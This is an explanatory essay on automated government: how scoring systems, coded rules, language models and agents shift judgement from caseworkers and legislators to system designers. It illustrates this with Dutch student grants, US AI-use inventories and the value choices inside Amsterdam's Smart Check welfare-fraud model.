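# Automated government and the role of human legislators and officials

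## Background: how governments come to act on machine-processed data

Automated government, which scholars also call government by algorithm, is the use of computer programs to prepare, recommend or make decisions that public authorities would otherwise leave to people. The programs range from a calculator that applies a fixed table of fines to software that reads documents and drafts a reply. Dutch administrators began using computers for student grants as early as the mid-1960s. Automation changes the work of both officials and legislators. Officials are people the state employs to apply or prepare policy, from benefits caseworkers to senior civil servants. Legislators are the elected members of bodies that make law, from town councils to national parliaments.

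### The chain of delegation

In a representative democracy, public decisions pass down a chain. Voters choose legislators, and with them a broad programme. Legislators turn the programme into law: who may have a benefit, what counts as an offence, how much money there is to spend. A minister, the politician at the head of a government department, settles what the law leaves open by issuing regulations and setting priorities. An agency translates the result into forms, procedures and instructions to staff. At the bottom, a caseworker establishes the facts of one person's case and decides which rule fits them. (In presidential systems voters also elect the head of the executive, who appoints the ministers, but the lower links look much the same.)

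On paper, each link answers to the one above it. *Controlling Bureaucracies*, a book on the democratic supervision of administrators, calls "control of the government by the governed" the heart of democracy but concedes that complete control is impossible. One reason is that no legislature foresees every case, so the law leaves officials discretion to choose between lawful outcomes. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe caseworkers who had to decide for themselves whether an applicant was employable, or whether a student's parents were "unwilling to pay", which changed the size of the grant. They build on the work of Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that the habits and shortcuts of officials who deal with the public face to face add up, over thousands of cases, to the policy that citizens actually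 experience.

States spent much of the twentieth century limiting this power. Superiors had to countersign decisions, legal staff checked some of them in advance, citizens could lodge objections, and courts could review the outcome. All of these controls assume that at some point a person made a decision and can explain it.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind consists of coded rules. A programmer writes a legal rule of the form "if this, then that" as software. Bovens and Zouridis describe Dutch speeding fines as working this way. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer produces and sends the fine with no further human step. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed sum whatever the circumstances.

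Statistical scores work differently, because nobody writes down the rule that leads from a case's features to its score. An analyst gives a program past cases whose outcomes the agency already knows, and the program finds which recorded features went with which outcome. It then gives each new case a number, such as the estimated chance that a claim is fraudulent. The agency picks a threshold, and the system flags, refuses or refers cases that score above it. In the United States, the FBI's field offices have used machine learning, the family of techniques behind such scores, to triage threats, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

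Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text by predicting what plausibly comes next, which lets them summarise and draft documents. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry plans to generate summary tables for budget requests and bill reviews automatically, and to use software to help draft meeting minutes. These are modest tasks, but a busy reader may look at a bill's summary table instead of the bill.

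An agent is a program, nowadays usually built around a language model, that carries out several steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. The same Korean ministry already runs one that searches social media and other sources for news and figures on AI abroad and analyses them. Government bodies receive its analysis every morning. This agent only informs officials, whereas one that could also file, pay or refuse would itself take administrative action. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates both have programmes to bring agents into administration.

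### Support or decision

The four kinds describe how a system works, but not how much it decides. In decision support, a system recommends, scores or drafts, and a person formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case. The speeding fine is an automated decision, and the Korean summary table is decision support. A statistical score can be either, depending on how the agency uses it.

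The distinction between decision support and automated decision-making is harder to apply in practice than to define. By the early 1980s, Dutch grant officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. In law this was decision support, and the officers remained formally responsible for each application, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, "they merely pressed a button".

American reporting rules run into the same difficulty. Federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses and mark the consequential ones. Under the Biden administration, the mark applied to systems affecting rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under the Trump administration, it applies to "high-impact" systems that form "the principal basis" for one. The second test is narrower, since a score can strongly influence an official's decision without being its principal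 basis. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had kept the mark on 85% of those that carried it before. Agencies removed it from 32, including the FBI's threat triage, and for more than half of the 32 they said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. That reading is defensible, but a threat that a program sorts to the bottom of the queue may wait a long time before anyone judges it.

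### How widely governments use them

The same inventories give the best official count for any one country. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum. Brookings counts 445 of the total, about one in eight, as high-impact. Uses of generative AI, which includes language models, grew fastest in the period for which there are separate figures. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that such uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

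The growth rate since 2024 is less certain than the total. Global Government Forum puts it at 105% and Brookings at 69%, because Global Government Forum starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses and Brookings from a larger one, evidently the 2,133 that PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives for that year's consolidated inventory. Agencies also report their own uses, not always in the same way, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report at all. FedScoop, a government technology news site, found that several agencies changed their entries around the deadline for high-impact systems to meet minimum safeguards or stop operating, in some cases by removing the high-impact label.

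A bigger limit is that the inventory counts each "use" once, whether it is a tool that three analysts open once a month or a program that is used on every claim an agency receives. The figures therefore show that these systems are common and spreading in one large government, but not how many decisions about people depend on them.

### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis still provide the standard account of how an agency changes as it comes to depend more on machine-processed data, which they divide into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, the official judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works within a program that sets the questions and largely determines what follows from the answers. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides the case, and the people who matter are its designers.

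| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work of the computer | Recording data | Assessing cases | Carrying out and controlling the whole process |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. At first, officials knew many of the students, sometimes phoned them, and decided largely as they saw fit. One decision gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Another time, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. Officials first used computers to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because a computer that prints decisions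 from a template needs categories of decision, and those categories need fixed items of information. This gradually reduced officials' discretion, though that was not its purpose. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 spelled out the assessment in detail, and from then on clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person considered the application only if the student objected. During the 1990s applicants began to enter their own data, and the clerks started to disappear too.

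Bovens and Zouridis still class the arrangement of 1986 as screen-level, apparently because people were typing. The label therefore covers both the officer of the early 1980s, who could reject the computer's proposal, and the clerk of 1986, who could not. For the applicant, that difference probably matters more than whether someone was typing.

Their second and more important finding is that much of the grants office's discretion moved into the design of its software. Somebody had to decide how the software would define a vague term, or which other agency's income data it would use. Caseworkers used to make choices of this sort, but each choice now applies to every student at once. The designers built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the program, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. Politicians had approved the budgets and legal amendments along the way,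 but according to Bovens and Zouridis nobody explicitly debated whether the change as a whole was desirable.

Bovens and Zouridis base their account on two Dutch agencies and limit it to what they call "decision-making factories", which process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Statutes with an if/then structure are easy to code, unlike those that only list the interests an official must weigh, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow the same path. They were also writing about coded rules. With a learned score or a draft from a language model, even the designer has not written out the step from the facts to the result, so their account of discretion moving from caseworker to programmer needs some revising.

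### The worry about governing machines

People worried about government by impersonal systems before there were computers. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as government through written rules, fixed competences and trained staff, in which citizens obey the law and not the person who enforces it. He thought it was faster and more precise than any earlier form of administration, and almost impossible to dismantle, but he also saw that it gets in the way of handling business "in a manner best adapted to the individuality of each case". This gave rise to two opposite fears, that officials have too much freedom and that rules allow no exceptions. Automation eases the first fear but heightens the second, which is why Bovens and Zouridis call the system-level agency the "zenith" of Weber's rational authority but also warn of a new arbitrariness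 caused by rigidity.

The idea of a machine that governs dates from 28 December 1948, when Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher of science, reviewed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in Le Monde. Dubarle started with a machine that could run a postal cheque office, then imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would gather data on production, markets and opinion, work out the likeliest course of events and find the most favourable decision. Drawing on game theory, he argued that a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field and could, without using force, leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan. The French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted the full article in *Règne machinal* (2021).

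Dubarle did not expect government by machine soon. One obstacle was the volume of data. A deeper one was that human affairs resemble a game whose rules the players change as they play, partly in reaction to the results, so predictions about people do not stay true. Opinion polls, for example, had just wrongly predicted that President Truman would lose his bid for re-election. Dubarle thought such predictions could become stable only if most people stayed ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or willingly handed their decisions to a few.

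Wiener quoted the article at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950). He feared that some people would use the machine to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought the machine itself was far too crude to take power. He complained that his own time had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what our purposes are to be. He also drew a distinction, which fits today's systems surprisingly well, between a decision machine that cannot learn, which will do exactly what its makers specified even if they did not want the result, and one that learns, which need not decide as we would have. He put some of the blame on offices that use people as cogs, which he considered machines too.

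The word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithm, came half a century later. The sociologist Aneesh (2002) used it in *Technologically Coded Authority* for the way companies control work through software, drawing on interviews at some 20 firms in the United States and India. His example is a bank teller whose screen will not accept an address in the field for a telephone number. Nobody orders the teller to comply or punishes disobedience, because the program offers no other way to do the job. Aneesh concluded that this kind of authority does not need legitimacy in Weber's sense, because there is no visible alternative to compare it with. Later writers applied the word to governments in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. The philosopher John Danaher has used this idea to argue that such government lacks legitimacy.

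### Two questions

The worry raises two separate questions. The first, a factual one, is whether human judgement in government shrinks as officials and legislators come to depend on these systems, or moves, for example from the caseworker to the designer. The second is whether a given loss of judgement matters, which must depend on the kind of decision. When officials at the Dutch grants office stopped looking out of the window to see who had come by car, they exercised less judgement, and students were probably better off. The speeding fines are a harder case. The prosecutor used to be able to lower the fine of a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that began in 1990, the law no longer allowed this, and the agency had no means of doing it.

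## Telling routine administration from the setting of values

Whether it matters that an automated system replaces an official depends on what the official had to judge. In routine administration, an official applies settled criteria to undisputed facts, as when a camera has recorded a driver going well over the speed limit. Value-setting means deciding which aims count, how to trade them off and who bears the consequences of errors. A parliament sets values when it decides that road safety justifies fining people who have not hurt anyone. Much of what governments do lies between the two, and scholars have argued about the boundary for well over a century. Sager and Rosser, in *The politics of the politics-administration dichotomy*, quote Dwight Waldo, a founder of the modern study of public administration, who thought that nothing was more central to the subject than the relationship between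 politics and administration.

### Politics and administration

Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist who later became US president, gave the classic statement of this distinction in an 1887 essay. American parties routinely rewarded their supporters with government jobs, and Wilson sided with reformers who wanted officials appointed on merit. Administration, he wrote, is "a field of business" and "lies outside the proper sphere of politics". Politics sets the tasks, and administration carries out public law in detail. He counted every application of a general law to a particular case as administration, including assessing taxes, delivering the mail and hanging a criminal. Even an act as grave as a hanging counts, because the hangman carries out a decision that other people have made.

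Wilson wrote that an administrator has "a will of his own" in choosing the means, and that the distinction lies between "general plans and special means". He wanted officials to have large powers, because the public can watch one powerful official more easily than a crowd of obscure ones, and he compared the citizen to a householder who leaves the cook to manage the fires and the ovens. He also admitted that anyone who tried to mark the boundary department by department would end up going "up hill and down dale". The weak point in his distinction is that the choice of means often changes what people get, so an official who is free to choose the means also has some say in the result.

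### Facts and values

Many of Wilson's successors reduced his distinction to one between deciding and doing. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later helped found artificial intelligence research, thought this was plainly wrong. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, he wrote that the task of deciding "pervades the entire administrative organization" (Simon, 1997). He thought decisions continued to be made after the people at the top had settled an organisation's general purpose.

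Simon therefore examined the premises on which a decision rests. According to *Herbert A. Simon*, a set of lecture notes on the book (Simonsen, 1994), he defined a value premise as one about what ought to be, "however certain", and a factual premise as one about what is, "however conjectural". His example is the foreman of a public park, who has to choose between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The foreman's factual premises concern budgets, working methods and unit costs, while his value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation, which come from legislation and from society at large.

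Under these definitions, even an unreliable forecast is a factual premise. If a program estimates that a claim has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, a better program may improve the estimate, but the threshold at which the agency stops the payment also rests on a value premise.

Simon knew that factual and value premises are hard to separate in practice. The foreman cuts the grass to keep the lawn neat, and he keeps it neat so that people will use the park. The neat lawn is therefore both an end and a means, and Simon conceded that analyzing means and ends does not successfully separate facts from values. He did not think that efficiency solved the problem either. An efficient agency gets the most of what it wants from its resources, but it first has to decide what it wants and how to compare one good with another. A benefits office may want to process as many claims as possible in a day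 or to pay as many people as possible the right amount, and it might need different software for each aim.

### Experts, politicians and machines

Simon's distinction suggests a division of labour in which politicians supply the values and experts the facts. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas examined this arrangement and two alternatives in a 1963 essay. He called this division of labour decisionist because the politician's final decision rests on grounds that no science can provide. Sager (2007) describes it as a model in which politics has little scientific information and dominates a professional administration. Habermas objected to the underlying belief that values are merely subjective and that nobody can argue rationally about them.

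On the technocratic model, experts analyse a situation until only one sensible course seems to remain, and the politician approves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas objected that this reduces practical questions about the good life to technical problems. He preferred a pragmatist model, in which experts and politicians keep correcting each other and the public can follow the argument. Suppose a minister wants the state to pay every benefit claim within a week. Her analysts tell her that this would mean checking fewer claims. She now has to decide how many wrong payments to accept, which she had no reason to think about before the analysis.

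If Habermas is right, politicians cannot settle all the values first and leave the rest to experts, because some value questions only come up during the technical work. This would be a problem for anyone who wants to write down an agency's aims once and build a program around them. The officials who sit between politicians and scientists may also matter more than Habermas suggests by pairing science with politics. Sager compared several models and found that the one that prevailed was a combination, in which a dominant administration had strong ties to the scientific community.

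In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written an early chatbot, asked which of these tasks people could give to a computer. He distinguished deciding, which is done by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. A program can decide which claims arrived after the deadline, but for Weizenbaum, whether to forgive a late one was a choice. He thought this kind of judgement comes from living a human life among other people.

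Weizenbaum claimed that computers cannot exercise judgement. This looks weaker now that a language model can write a fluent and often sensible opinion on whether someone's excuse is reasonable. He also held that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, even if computers could do them. Better software does not refute this second claim, but anyone who defends it needs a reason other than the machine's poor performance.

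### How applying a rule makes policy

All of these distinctions face the objection that officials make policy whenever they apply it. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, a history and defence of the idea, traces the objection to a 1933 essay by Luther Gulick, an American scholar of administration. Gulick argued that a government employee who has any discretion is "by circumstances compelled to determine policy". Paul Appleby went further in 1949 and held that the difference depended on rank, since people at each level regard whatever they or their superiors decide as policy and whatever they can leave to those below as administration. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, would regard the staff manual as policy, while a minister would regard it as administration. Waldo recalled that by the 1950s people commonly dismissed the whole distinction as an "outworn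 if not ludicrous creed".

Legislators cannot remove officials' discretion simply by drafting more carefully, as Herbert Kaufman explains in his part of an encyclopedia entry written with Long and Simon. General directives leave officials to supply the specifics, but if legislators add more detail, some instructions will contradict each other, and an official can then justify almost any course. Even when an order is perfectly clear, officials can carry it out energetically or stall, and Kaufman thought such choices determine a policy's effects more than its text does. Automation removes this last source of discretion from single cases, but the programmer must still resolve the vagueness and contradictions.

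The best-known form of the objection is Lipsky's argument that officials' shortcuts add up to policy. His street-level bureaucrats, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, take shortcuts because they have too many cases and too little time. A caseworker with sixty files, for example, might ask everyone who gives illness as an excuse for a doctor's letter, because hearing each story would take too long. No legislator has voted for that requirement, but it decides the outcome for people who were ill at home and never saw a doctor. If her colleagues do the same, it is the policy of the office.

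Lawyers approach the same problem through the contrast between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 65 km/h" is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Whoever writes a rule settles most questions in advance, so drivers know what is allowed and a camera can enforce it. But a rule sometimes catches the wrong people. A driver doing 70 on an empty road breaks the limit, while one doing 60 in thick fog does not. A standard can deal with both drivers correctly, but a police officer or judge must decide afterwards what was reasonable, and two officers may disagree. In effect, the official who applies a standard finishes writing the law. Rules leave officials less room to do this, although police who ignore anything under 70 have raised the limit in practice.

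### A difference of degree

The usual reply accepts most of this but denies that it abolishes the distinction. Overeem grants that politics and administration overlap in policymaking, but says this no more makes them identical than twilight makes day and night identical. Officials who decide questions a legislature left open have not also decided the ones it settled. He also regards the distinction as a norm for how politicians and officials should behave, and showing that people sometimes break a norm does not refute it.

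Overeem concedes that a norm everybody ignored would be of little use, so it matters whether this one affects anybody's conduct. He cites a study by Steven Maynard-Moody and Marisa Kelly, who analysed 54 stories that public managers told about their dealings with elected politicians. They considered the distinction "intellectually untenable" but found that it guided how the managers understood their work. This evidence is suggestive at best. Overeem warns that in surveys and interviews, on which most research in this field relies, people may give the answers they think they ought to give. The same doubt applies to stories, which are better evidence that officials believe in the norm than that it restrains them. Waldo came to see advantages in the separation as well as drawbacks, and Overeem quotes his remark that it "gives room for maneuver".

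The difference between rules and standards is also a matter of degree. A standard becomes more like a rule when a manual lists the illnesses that count as a good excuse, or when judges follow an earlier court decision. A rule becomes more like a standard as legislators add exceptions. So it is more useful to ask how much of a decision someone has already settled than whether the decision is political or administrative. The more the legislature has settled, the less it risks by leaving the rest to a junior clerk or a program. Before an agency can automate a standard with coded rules, it must make the standard more precise, and someone must have the authority to choose the definitions. At the Dutch grants office, the designers defined the vague terms in the law.

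### A late benefit claim

Suppose the law gives people who lose their jobs one month to claim a benefit. Anyone who claims later loses a month's payment, unless they had a "reasonable excuse". A woman claims eleven days late and explains that she was ill.

Checking whether a claim was late is routine. An official compares the claim's date with the deadline, and a computer can do this just as well, provided someone has decided whether the date of posting or the date of arrival counts.

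Interpreting the excuse raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is the factual question of how ill she was and for how long, which a doctor's letter may answer. The second is how much effort the state should expect from a sick person before it penalises her for being late. A week in hospital at the end of the month would persuade nearly everyone to excuse her. Depression that left her unable to open her post is a harder case, partly because it may leave no record and partly because conscientious officials may disagree about what she could have managed. The legislators have decided that illness can excuse lateness, but they have left the official to decide how much illness is enough.

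Her illness and the date of her claim are irrelevant to whether lateness should cost a month's payment, a week's payment or nothing. Some facts do matter, such as how much trouble late claims cause and whether the penalty makes people claim sooner. But even with all these facts, someone would have to weigh the convenience of the office against the hardship of people who go a month without money. Whoever picks the penalty is setting a value, and so is a chatbot that fills in fees and distances when it drafts a by-law. Once the legislature has adopted the penalty, deducting it is routine.

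### Four questions

The following four-question test combines these arguments, but none of the writers proposed it in this form. A decision is routine if the answer to every question is yes.

1. Has someone with the authority to do so settled the criterion?
2. Are the facts undisputed, after the person affected has had a chance to dispute them?
3. Do reasonable people agree about the aim?
4. Can the agency reverse the outcome and make good the loss?

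The question about the criterion comes from Wilson and from the contrast between rules and standards, and the question about facts comes from Simon. Habermas and Weizenbaum both give reasons to ask about the aim, because calculation cannot settle a disagreement about what to pursue. None of their distinctions involves reversal. It belongs in the test because setting values includes deciding who bears the consequences of errors, and when an agency cannot undo its mistake, the person affected bears them.

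| | Was the claim late? | Was illness a reasonable excuse? | Should lateness cost a month's payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion settled | Yes | In part | No, this is the choice of a criterion |
| Facts undisputed | Usually | Often not | No, the penalty's effects are uncertain |
| Agreement about the aim | Yes | Broadly, but not on how much to expect of the sick | No |
| Outcome reversible | Yes, by paying the arrears | Yes, if she appeals in time | For future claims, but earlier claimants may never get their money |

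The remedy depends on which question gets a "no". If nobody has settled the criterion, or people disagree about the aim, the decision should go to someone with the authority to set it, which in important matters means legislators. If the facts are in dispute, someone has to hear the claimant and look at the evidence. If the outcome is irreversible, the agency should take more care even when everything else is clear. The hanging in Wilson's example is administration by his definition, but it fails this test because it can't be undone.

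The test doesn't account for how much is at stake, so some trivial decisions go to too high a level of government. Simon's foreman, for example, may have to choose between tulips and roses. Nobody has settled the criterion, and people disagree about what looks nice, but a town council that debated every flower bed would have little time for other work.

The test fails more seriously in the other direction. If the law in the example had no exception for a reasonable excuse, and the woman were late because the agency's own letter gave her the wrong deadline, all four answers would be yes. The legislature would have settled the criterion, she would not deny the date of her claim, few people object to deadlines, and the agency could easily repay her. The test would therefore let a program deduct the month's payment without anyone looking at the case, which most people would consider unfair. The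 Dutch drivers who could no longer get a lower fine by showing that a traffic sign had been missing were in much the same position.

However, the criterion also determines which facts are relevant, and the letter is not one of them. One could add a fifth question about whether the criterion leaves out anything that ought to count in this case. But somebody would have to examine every case to answer it, which is the work that treating a decision as routine is meant to avoid.

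## The value choices inside a scoring system

Producing a fraud score requires value choices, even though the score looks like a factual premise in Simon's sense, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be false. People have to decide what the score is for, which records to build it from and which mistakes to tolerate. Facts help with these decisions but do not settle them. Legislators have rarely made these decisions, often because they don't know the questions exist.

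Amsterdam has left an unusually full record of such a project. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed and tried out Smart Check, a model (a program that turns facts about a case into a score) designed to flag welfare applications for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of it through a public records request. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their joint account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds a technical audit.

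The table lists the decisions in roughly the order they come up at an agency that builds its own score. The last column is a generalisation with many exceptions.

| Step | Value choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What counts as success | Senior officials |
| Proxy | What to measure in place of fraud | Analysts, within the limits of the agency's records |
| Past cases | Whose earlier judgements to treat as correct | Analysts, relying on caseworkers' files |
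| Inputs | Which facts may count against a person | Analysts and legal advisers |
| Accuracy and fairness | Which errors matter, and between which groups to compare them | Analysts |
| Threshold | How many honest people to trouble for each fraud found | Analysts, or whoever set the software's default |
| After the flag | Who waits, and who has to prove what | Managers of the investigating department |

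### Aim and proxy

Amsterdam wanted to use its scoring system to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems with a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its caseworkers. Officials projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) emphasizes debt, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

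These aims can conflict. An office that cared only about preventing debt would investigate more people to stop wrong payments early, while one that cared only about leaving people in peace would investigate hardly anyone. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would have required similar skills and probably some of the same data. Officials in the welfare department had chosen the project's aim, and the elected city council heard of the project only in March 2023, the month the officials planned to start the pilot.

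The builders must next choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the thing the policy is about. No agency has a record of every fraud, so it has to predict something that its files do contain. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which covers innocent mistakes as well as deceit. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives the example of scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can observe all crimes, so the builders of these scores use later arrests. But police in the United States arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, so the score partly predicts what the police will do. Other proxies fail for simpler reasons. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated what people had earned each fortnight by averaging their income over the year, which gave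 wrong figures for people whose earnings varied.

### Past cases and inputs

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, each of which city employees had labelled according to whether they found something wrong. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If employees had judged one ethnic group more harshly than others, the program would have treated that bias as a real difference between the groups.

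The files also left out almost everyone who had not been under suspicion. More than half of the cases in them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. In Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*, a Dutch data protection officer describes this circularity in a different project, which looked for benefit fraud in poor neighbourhoods: "We will find fraud here because we have looked". An agency can reduce the problem by investigating a random sample of applications, but someone must agree to trouble some people whom the agency has no reason to suspect.

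Builders must also decide whether one idea of normal behaviour fits everybody. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from taking food stamps because a program had flagged their sales as suspicious. Customers made large purchases minutes apart, often for round sums. Mulligan and Bamberger explain that the stores served East African Muslim families. The women often shopped in groups of two or three, and because many families lacked transport, they bought a lot on each trip. They also ordered halal meat by the dollar and sometimes bought a whole goat for the freezer. A separate model for such stores might have classified these purchases as normal. Whether to build one is a policy decision, since it means treating some groups differently to judge them accurately.

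Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and they avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity. Rotterdam's fraud score used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Leaving out a sensitive fact does not guarantee equal treatment, because other facts may correlate with it. For example, recent immigrants may well have had more addresses than people who grew up in the country. To check whether the model treated people of different nationalities equally, Amsterdam had to look up the nationalities it had left out and compare the results.

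### Which errors count as unfair

That comparison requires a measure of fairness. The *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven's technical university (TU/e), notes that computer scientists have developed many such measures in the past decade and that Amsterdam wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. Lighthouse Reports applied four common measures to the first version of Smart Check.

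| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of those with nothing wrong does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

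The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of applications that really did deserve investigation. The figures above imply a base rate of about 47% among the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% among the others. (Both depend on the judgement of the people who checked the applications.)

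A simpler example shows why tuning cannot remove the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 200 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In both groups, a program flags 80% of the faulty applications and 10% of the correct ones, so people who submit correct applications are equally likely to be flagged in either group. In group A, it flags 160 people rightly and 80 wrongly, so a third of its flags are mistakes. In group B, it flags 80 rightly and 90 wrongly, so more than half are mistakes. The share of mistaken flags is higher in group B because fewer of its applications are faulty, even though the program flags faulty and correct applications at the same rates in both groups.

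The agency could make the flags equally reliable by setting a higher threshold for group B. Then a blameless person in group B would be less likely to be flagged than one in group A, and the program would miss more of group B's errors. As long as the base rates differ, no program that wrongly flags anyone can satisfy all four measures at once. Even a program that made no mistakes would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and so fail statistical parity. A more accurate model can sometimes improve several measures together, so Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another is too strong.

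Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. This is a reasonable choice, but a councillor might not expect that it can leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. With the base rates above, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one 37%, because the wrongful flags would have been spread over a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

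### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how the agency weighs two kinds of harm. Suppose that wrongly flagging an honest person does harm F, that missing a fraud does harm M, and that the chance of fraud in a given case is p. If the agency flags the case, the harm it should expect is (1 − p) × F, because it wrongs an honest person with probability 1 − p. If it lets the case go, the expected harm is p × M. Flagging does less harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

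p > F / (F + M).

If a missed fraud costs 1,000 and a wrongful flag costs 250, the threshold for investigation is 250 / 1,250, or 0.2. If counting the harm to the wrongly accused raises the cost of a wrongful flag to 4,000, the threshold becomes 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.8. The same claimant, with a 50% chance of fraud, is investigated in the first case but not in the second.

The agency can estimate M, at least in part, from the money it loses. It can also measure some of F, such as how long an investigation delays a payment. But F also includes the distress of someone who waits for rent money while an investigator goes through her bank statements. Somebody has to decide how to weigh her distress against the city's money, because no data set contains the answer. An analyst who picks a threshold because it gives good results in testing makes that decision without noticing.

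Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. If that score had been a true probability, the formula would imply that the city considered a needless investigation slightly worse than a missed case. But the program was trained on files in which over half of the cases were worth investigating, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. If the real share among applicants was closer to the 7% that caseworkers flagged, and the applicants were otherwise like the training cases, a score of 0.56 corresponded to a probability of about 9%. The city was then acting as though missing a case was ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. The calculation is rough, but probably no one in Amsterdam intended such a ratio.

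Sometimes the threshold is just the product's default. Mulligan and Bamberger describe Amazon's face-matching software, which some American police forces used to help identify suspects. By default it accepted matches at 80% confidence, although Amazon's guide recommended 99% or more for many police uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union ran the software at the default, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees.

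Other agencies rank people and work down the list until the money runs out, so the budget in effect sets the threshold. Moon and Guha (2026) compared strict ranking with a system that gives each category a fixed share in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. They used figures from homeless shelters in a large North American city, where refugees were more likely than other residents to be in families, and supposed that the city put families ahead of single adults. With housing for only 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it would make a refugee's chance of housing 26% higher. Someone who was not a refugee might well resent that, even though nobody had decided to favour refugees. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults reduced the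 refugees' advantage to 13%.

Moon and Guha also show mathematically that, under strict ranking, a small change in the budget can greatly alter two groups' relative chances if one group was getting almost nothing. A budget cut can therefore change how a system treats different groups even if the software stays the same. Their model is deliberately simple and the 70–30 split is arbitrary, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism. Fixed shares are not neutral either, because some single adults then get a home before some families.

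### What a flag leads to

The harm of a wrongful flag depends largely on what the agency does next. Amsterdam's Smart Check was decision support, in the terms used here. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes how one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another carried out the investigation, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. Staff received training and instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much.

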